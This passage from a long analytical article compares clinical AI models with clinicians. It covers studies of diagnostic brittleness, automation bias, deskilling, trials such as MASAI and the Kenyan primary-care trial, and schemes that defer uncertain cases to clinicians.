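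Kim's team also gave their test to physicians, who got a third of the questions wrong. MedEinst compares models only with other models, so a 52% rate of keeping the old diagnosis could be worse than a doctor's, similar or better. Physicians approved the pairs, but this doesn't show how well they would have done on the test, because they knew what they were checking, and it is easier to confirm that a detail fits a diagnosis than to notice it unprompted. GPT-5 was also one of the judges.

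mARC is therefore better evidence on how models compare with doctors, while MedEinst is better evidence that a model can give the right diagnosis for a typical patient and miss the detail that makes the next one different. Neither used real patients.

### Replacing the right answer

According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 questions from a standard medical test and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient in each question unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was now the only correct choice in 68 of the questions.

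| Model | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Questions, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38.2 | 26 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy, which fits the later results on mARC. A fall in accuracy does not prove that a model was only matching patterns. A model that recognises the right answer from similar questions would do worse once that answer is removed, but people may also find such questions harder, because they have to rule out every other option.

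### The same patient in different words

Models often failed to change their answer when Bedi's questions required it, but they can also change it when they should not. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword cases from online health forums, cancer care and medical exams. Some new versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, after the team had excluded cases where it mattered medically. Others made the patient sound more emotional or more unsure.

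Five models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient in each case could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the patient used colourful, emotional language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by about 16.

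A change of tone can be medically relevant, since a patient who describes pain more dramatically may be in more pain. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on only the cases where most physicians gave the same answer before and after the rewording. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
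| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians had two advantages in these comparisons. First, the correct answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians who read the original version, so each of them helped decide what counted as right. Three people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would match their own majority 75% of the time on average, because all three would agree a quarter of the time and two of the three would agree otherwise. GPT-4o had no vote and still matched the physicians on the original cases, so its score there is more impressive than it looks.

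Second, the table includes only cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same, so their own scores could hardly fall. It shows that some models changed their advice in cases where the physicians' majority did not, but not that physicians are immune to wording. The effect also varied greatly between models. MedGemma-27B barely changed on two of the three decisions, although it was the least accurate model on the original cases.

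The models were also more likely than physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and rewording often made this worse. HCPLive (2024) reported that two earlier models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, identified most emergency patients who needed an intervention but also recommended it for many who did not, and that resident physicians did better overall. Like a sepsis alert set to a low threshold, this tendency burdens staff and patients who did not need the visit.

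Irrelevant information can do similar damage. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 downloadable models on 200 radiology questions, each with a short clinician-written explanation that supported the right answer. Adding one distracting sentence lowered average accuracy only from 94.1% to 92.5%, but errors that could seriously harm a patient rose by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5% of answers.

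One safeguard is to let a model decline to answer when it is unsure, as the COMPOSER sepsis model does with unfamiliar patients. Shidara and colleagues recommend this and found that newer models' consistency across repeated answers was a usable signal of uncertainty. In the radiology results, however, the models' average confidence without any supporting explanation, measured in a similar way, was 95% when they were right and 88% when they made a potentially harmful mistake. A threshold between such close figures would let many dangerous answers through or hold back many good ones.

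### A model that reads its own earlier estimate

A hospital patient's condition changes, so a model may have to assess the same person several times. If its first assessment goes into the record, the model will read it the next time. Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied this situation in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of 2,000 intensive care patients in Boston. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours.

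In the key experiment, the researchers kept the patient's current data the same and changed only the earlier estimate supplied to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% increased the model's new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. In a second group of patients, for whom the model predicted the need for drugs to support blood pressure, the shift was 24.5 points.

About a third (26.2 out of 80) of the change in the old estimate therefore carried over to the new one. If the same fraction carried over each time, an initial error of 60 points would add about 20 points to the next estimate and six or seven to the one after that. The error would fade under this simple assumption, but a patient may have received the wrong treatment in the meantime.

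Giving some weight to an earlier assessment is reasonable, and doctors do it too, but it can make the new estimate less accurate. When Qwen3-8B was given its own previous estimates, its error grew in 46% of later assessments and shrank in 30%. The model also responded more to worsening than to improvement. A strong worsening in breathing measurements raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while a matching improvement lowered it by only 26. A recovering patient could therefore keep a high risk score for too long.

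Telling the model to look at the current evidence first, or warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong, weakened the pull of that estimate by little more than one point and did not make the new estimates more accurate. Zeng and Zhang had more success with a filter outside the model. The filter let the earlier estimate influence the result only when the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction, and otherwise used a fresh estimate. This removed almost all of the added error, but the filter allowed that influence in fewer than 6% of cases, and the filtered estimates were on average no more accurate than fresh ones.

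The 26-point figure comes from one small model that was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55 with or without the earlier estimates. A model that can learn little from the current data may rely more on an earlier estimate. Zeng and Zhang ran a related but weaker test on eight models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Seeing earlier estimates increased the average error in all eight, by between 0.4 and 3.6 points. Larger versions were less affected in two model families and more affected in a third. These results are a good reason to test any system that takes its own notes as input, but they are weak evidence about the largest models.

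### Before the case is complete

Most of these tests supply every relevant fact at the start, but a real patient arrives with a few complaints, and somebody has to decide what to ask. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study that gave 21 models the details of 29 published cases in stages. Every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, but failed more than 80% of the time at the earlier stage of producing an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the best overall scores, at 78%.

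Yet a model has also outperformed doctors when very little information was available. Harrison's *AI in the Emergency Department* describes a 2026 study in *Science* that used written records from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when the patient had just arrived, OpenAI's o1 identified the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% for two doctors.

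One good guess was enough to succeed in the Boston study, whereas the other study required a suitable list of diagnoses. Strict marking may also partly explain why all 21 models had failure rates above 80%. For an unusual patient, the list matters more, because the dangerous condition is often not the most likely one. Sivanathan and colleagues report that o1, despite its advantage elsewhere, was not significantly better than the physicians at including diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

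Its information had also passed through a clinician, who had decided what to ask and what to write down. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,298 members of the public that removed this step. When researchers entered complete descriptions of medical scenarios, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of them. People who described the same scenarios to the models in their own words identified one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without AI. The models often mentioned the right condition, but did not get the missing details from the person or make sure that the person reached the right conclusion.

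### Language models in working clinics

Few studies have tested whether language models help real patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Models outperformed people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. OpenAI made almost two-thirds of the models tested.

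One of the largest trials took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the clinics' electronic record with or without advice from a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. Those in the trial saw more than 9,000 patients between April and July 2025. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that the tool ran on GPT-4o in earlier routine use.

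| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The uneven spread of the groups across clinics helps to explain the reversal. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

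An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that the model had given with its most serious warnings. The panel rated 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The tool caused no serious harm in the trial. These results are reassuring for ordinary primary care, the setting the trial tested. But about 60% of the patients had a fever or infection and only 1.5% were over 55, so the trial included few older patients who had several illnesses and took many drugs, for whom the usual treatment is most likely to be wrong.

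An evaluation of SHAKED in *Nature Medicine* followed sicker patients. The system, at Rambam hospital in Haifa, combines several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments in the emergency department. Yesil (2026) reports the results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* but doesn't name the models. Over four weeks, 1,138 patients went through two parallel units, one with SHAKED and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. But the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes shorter with the system, a difference that could be due to chance.

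Doctors' use of the system also fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. A doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes the whole decline to fatigue, but tiredness within a shift would not by itself make use fall from week to week. Some doctors may have tried the system out of curiosity and found that they rarely needed it. Doctors were more likely to use it for radiology consultations.

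The developers have since reported better results. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they said six months of use had cut the time needed to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. The system may have improved, or staff may have learned to use it, but these figures lack the comparison with a parallel unit that made the four-week study informative.

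SHAKED has also reportedly caught a broken-leg case. *Rambam Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies*, from AFORAM, an organisation that supports the hospital, describes a young woman who arrived with what looked like a stroke. As the team prepared to start the stroke protocol, the system flagged that she had had complex dental work two weeks earlier, which can lead to an infection. If the account is accurate, the software caught the exception here, unlike in Henderson, where a nurse did. One success chosen by the hospital's supporters doesn't show how often the system finds such facts, or how often it raises a false lead that delays treatment for a real stroke.

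Studies of more independent systems have tended to leave out unusual patients. Sivanathan and colleagues, some of whom work for Atman Labs, describe a test in which AMIE, Google's conversational system, took histories from 100 urgent care patients. Clinic staff had excluded emergencies, each patient had a single main complaint, and a physician supervised every conversation. They also describe a study of an autonomous primary care system, which they do not name. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters in which its confidence passed a threshold, and in 87.0% of those that fell below it. The study had left out patients with several unrelated problems or no clear diagnosis.

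## 2020 to 2026: clinicians and algorithms on the same patients

A fair comparison of a model with clinicians tests both on the same patients, including some from places not used to train the model. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) covers 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. About four in five models worked from scans, tissue slides or similar tests. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

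| Where the test took place | AI | Clinicians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | <.001 |
| Same city or country as the developers | 82.9% | 77.3% | <.001 |
| Another city or country | 74.1% | 76.3% | .45 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | .48 |

Where the models were tested outside the place they were developed, their accuracy was almost nine points lower and the clinicians' was one point lower. Brittleness could explain this, but so could harder tasks, because the two rows come from different studies of different diseases. The clinicians also had an advantage, because those in the second city were probably assessing the kind of patients they saw every day, while the model was being used in a new place.

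The 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance, but that does not prove that models and clinicians were equally accurate. In lower-middle-income countries the models trailed clinicians by 5.5 points, but only about eight studies came from these countries and the gap was not significant. The literature search ended in January 2024, so the review includes few language models. Chen and colleagues argue that a model that matches a competent clinician could still help where specialists are scarce, but they warn that overworked clinicians with poor equipment may set a low standard.

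### How clinicians handle exceptions

Hart, the nurse in Henderson, understood how kidneys work, so he could see the danger of the fluids without statistics on dialysis patients. Causal knowledge like this lets a clinician work out what will probably happen to a patient unlike any she has treated. A statistical model needs data from earlier patients of the same kind, and there may be hardly any. A clinician can also sense that a case is odd before she can explain why, and then examine the patient again or phone a relative.

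Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured what such extra information is worth. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw either the image alone or the image with the patient's clinical history, an AI model's prediction, or both. The history included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the model used. The study treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

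The radiologists' errors were 4% smaller when they had the history. Part of this modest gain may arise because the five specialists had read the history too. Still, even among patients to whom the model gave similar scores, the radiologists' estimates helped to predict the specialists' verdict, so the radiologists had information that the model's scores did not capture.

### Errors in both directions

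Emergency doctors have to decide which patients to test for a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for testing decisions that did not match it. A doctor may have noticed something that was not in the record, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer also checked patients' outcomes to judge whether the mismatches were mistakes. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who did not benefit, and failed to test patients at predictably high risk, some of whom went on to suffer serious complications or die.

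It is hard to judge whether untested patients needed a test, since nobody knows what it would have shown. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that some shifts test more patients than others, and that patients do not choose their shift. This natural experiment confirmed that doctors tested some patients needlessly and failed to test others who needed it. Money or fear of lawsuits could explain the needless tests, but neither easily explains both errors at once. Faulty judgement is the more likely cause. Doctors seemed to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A doctor who does this is following a rigid rule of her own, which fails patients who have a heart attack without chest pain.

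Clinicians can also anchor on a first impression. Ly and colleagues (2023) studied 108,019 people with heart failure who came to veterans' emergency departments short of breath. Doctors tested 13.2% of them for a blood clot in the lungs. When the triage note mentioned heart failure, the testing rate was 4.6 percentage points lower, although about the same share of patients eventually turned out to have a clot. Tiredness also affects clinicians' decisions. Linder and colleagues (2014) found that the odds of a primary care clinician prescribing antibiotics for a respiratory infection were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first.

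These weaknesses add to the inconsistency and poor feedback that Meehl and his colleagues described. They also matter for safety because hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch a model's mistakes.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the model had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they could see the model's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to it, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4% longer.

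Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the model gave a low probability of disease and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hindered those who had been confident that the patient was healthy.

This happened because the radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The model, working from the same shadow, also gives 25%. If she mistakes that for new evidence, she triples the odds again to 9 to 9, or 50%.

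The same radiologist can make both errors. She changes her mind too little when the model detects something she has missed, and too much when it repeats what she has already seen. A reader who perfectly combined her own reading with the model's prediction would have had an AUROC of 0.88. The model dates from 2019, and a newer one might raise all these figures, but a more accurate model would not by itself help radiologists recognize which part of its prediction is new to them.

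### When the advice is wrong

The radiologists in Agarwal's study used a model that was usually right. Clinicians who are supposed to correct for a brittle model also have to recognise when it is failing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes this harder.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. They then received predictions from a reasonably accurate model for three patients and from a deliberately biased one for three others. One biased model gave a high probability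 of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations were coloured maps showing which parts of the X-ray most influenced the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the map for the age-biased model highlighted signs of low bone density instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the map could have discarded the prediction, but the explanations recovered only about two points of the loss, a difference that could be due to chance.

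The figures in the first column imply that users would be better off without the model if more than about one patient in five received a biased prediction. At that rate, the gain on the other four (0.8 × 2.9 = 2.3 points) roughly equals the loss on the fifth (0.2 × 11.3 = 2.3). Such failures may be much rarer than that in a hospital similar to the one that supplied the training data, but they could be more common after a change of scanner or patients.

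Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong suggestions from an algorithm. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. No real patient depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than they would be at work.

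### Wrong advice from a language model

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials that gave physicians access to a language model. In the first, GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though it did well alone. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about treatment but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. None of the trials showed that a physician with AI reliably does better than the AI alone, but they used prepared cases, which suit a model working alone.

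*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that directly tested the effect of wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

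| | Correct advice | Three of six wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the reasoning score was 14 points lower in the group offered some flawed advice. Since the advice was sound in half of that group's cases, the drop in the other half was probably about twice as large. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

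In *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, an account of a review by Stanford and Harvard researchers, Handler (2026) cites this trial as evidence that wrong AI advice can leave doctors worse off than they would be without AI. The trial cannot establish this because every participant had access to AI. Jabbour's experiment first measured the same clinicians without AI, so it can establish the effect.

Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as AI without seeing its suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion in 56.9% of cases when they could see it and in 40.4% when it was hidden from them. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .09). Even if it is real, most of the agreement with wrong suggestions came from cases that misled both doctors and software, not from automation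 bias.

### Citations, lists and warning lights

Several teams have tried to help doctors tell good advice from bad. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer questions alone, then to read the system's answer and sources and revise if they wished. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the question, since the study had no group that did so without AI.

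The citations made doctors more willing to accept advice of both kinds.

| | A citation seemed to support the system | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Doctors may have been more likely to see support in a source when they already found the answer plausible. Still, the system was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 66% of the others. A doctor who relies on citations will therefore usually be right, and will be misled mainly when a real source appears to support a false answer.

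*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians followed the model's wrong diagnoses more often when it presented them in a list of possibilities, although Berner's experts had found useful suggestions in such lists in 1994.

A 2026 trial had more success with warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a coloured traffic light based on the average rating that three other language models gave the recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

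The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors, and three independent models have a good chance of noticing an altered answer. They may be much worse at catching mistakes that language models tend to share. If one model misjudges an unusual patient, the other three could make the same mistake, and the light would then be green.

Some groups of clinicians are harder to mislead than others. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but relied mostly on their own judgment. Specialists may also have less to gain from such advice, and the doctors who most need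 the help are often the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists removed much of the benefit.

### Learning that a model is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used an invented disease and drug to test whether physicians stop trusting a bad model after watching it fail. An AI had supposedly classified 60 patients as either highly or barely sensitive to the drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was unrelated to the drug's actual effect. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

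The 105 physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50. Their treatment decisions contributed to this error, because at those rates about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, so the label appeared to work. To see that it didn't, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

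That explanation does not account for the second experiment, in which the drug was useless and 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. Another 118 physicians still rated the drug at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The task was very artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, so trusting the label at first was reasonable, and a real patient would have offered other clues. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge these limits. But their participants learned every patient's outcome within seconds, which hospital doctors rarely do.

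### Do doctors lose skill?

A clinician can catch a model's mistakes only while she can still do the job without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the share fell to 22.4% of 648 patients. The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive when it was off, and Handler cites the study when listing the risks of over-reliance.

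The main objection is that the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so other changes between the periods could explain the drop. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have hurried. The patients may also have differed.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, which supports these doubts. Lost skill could explain that drop only if the AI failed to make up for it, whereas a heavier workload or healthier patients would lower the rate with or without the AI. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill, although habits of attention might change faster. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI for a year,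 then compare them with the other doctors when neither group has it.

### One reader or two

If clinicians often combine their judgement badly with a model's, a hospital can instead divide patients between the clinicians and the model. The largest trial of this idea is MASAI, in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it (Lund University, 2026). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

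Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors then diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last round. This is a better test than counting the cancers found at screening, because the extra cancers found can include slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

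| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial included 105,934 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Epocrates (2026) reports that the improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = .031), and an earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

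ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the first row as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin, and it succeeded. With roughly 80 to 90 interval cancers in each group, the data are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more, so the 12% could be chance.

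The arrangement limits the damage from a brittle model. If the software gives a cancer a low score, one reader still examines the woman's mammogram. That reader may be less careful after seeing the low score, as Dratsch's radiologists might have been, but evidently this did not outweigh the benefits in this trial. The trial tested one AI product in one country, so a clinic with different mammography machines would still need to test the scores on its own patients.

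In a non-randomised study in Germany, radiologists could choose whether to consult an AI system. Handler reports that those who consulted it found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms.

### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

MASAI kept a radiologist for every woman. Under deferral, the software decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a clinician. A simple version works like this:

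1. The model gives each patient a probability of disease, p. Its confidence is whichever is larger, p or 1 − p, so predictions of 3% and 97% both have a confidence of 97%.
2. Developers collect past patients for whom they have the model's prediction, a clinician's independent answer and the true diagnosis.
3. They find the level of confidence below which the clinician was right more often than the model, and make it the threshold.
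4. In use, the model decides the cases above the threshold. A clinician decides the others, ideally without seeing the model's prediction.

The gain comes from the two being good at different cases. In this invented example, the model is confident about 700 of 1,000 patients.

| Correct answers | 700 confident cases | 300 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 665 (95%) | 195 (65%) | 860 |
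| Clinician alone | 616 (88%) | 240 (80%) | 856 |
| Deferral | 665 | 240 | 905 |

Together, the model and the clinician make about a third fewer errors than either would alone, even though neither has improved. If the clinician were better than the model by the same amount on every case, deferral would save her time but would not improve accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the X-rays in their study between radiologists and the model, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases would go either to the model alone or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist who could see the model's prediction. That would change if radiologists learned to combine the prediction with their own reading properly. A milder approach is to withhold only some of the model's recommendations from the clinician, which *From model failure to system harm* lists as a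 way to reduce automation bias.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed a deferral system called CoDoC and tested it on past mammograms from British screening. Compared with two readers and an arbiter, it produced 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Because these results were calculated from stored records, they do not show how radiologists would perform if they read only difficult cases, or whether they would keep their skills after handing over the easy ones.

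### Confident and wrong

Deferral to a clinician depends on the model's confidence being low when its prediction is likely to be wrong. This can hold well for patients who resemble those in the training data and fail for patients who don't, because the confidence score does not measure that resemblance.

Suppose developers train a model to detect heart attacks from a single troponin measurement. In their data, patients without a heart attack have values around 2 and patients with one have values around 6, in invented units. The model learns this formula:

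ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2 × (troponin − 4)

A troponin value of 4 gives a 50% probability of a heart attack, and a value of 6 gives 98%. A man on dialysis then arrives with a value of 12. Kidney disease can keep troponin high for years without a heart attack, but the training data included nobody like him. The formula gives him a probability above 99.9999%, because its confidence grows with distance from the dividing line at 4. Unusual patients are often far from that line. With a threshold of 95%, the software decides his case without a doctor, while an ordinary patient with a value of 4.5 (73%) is sent to one.

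A fixed list of answers has a similar effect. When a patient's condition was not on the Leeds program's list, the program could still give a high probability to the listed condition that best fitted the symptoms. Handler describes a 2025 study in which language models also tended to commit strongly to an answer even when the case was ambiguous.

Developers can add a separate check on how closely a patient resembles the training data, as COMPOSER's developers did for sepsis. This check would probably flag the man with a troponin of 12, but it would miss a second dialysis patient whose troponin is 6, because that value is ordinary and the model has no input for dialysis. His dialysis is a broken-leg case, which only someone outside the model can take into account. Clinicians therefore need a way to take back cases that the software decided with high confidence.

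Stricter checks also send more patients to clinicians, who have to be available to see them. This happened in Thai clinics when Google's system rejected photographs.

Hospitals can look for confident errors by sending a random sample of the cases the software decides to a clinician who does not know its answers. If the software decides 700 cases a month, a 5% sample is 35 cases. The clinician should find one or two errors in that sample if the software is 95% accurate, and about seven if it is 80% accurate. A check of this size would reveal a large failure within a month or two, but it could easily miss a fault that affects only a few patients on dialysis.
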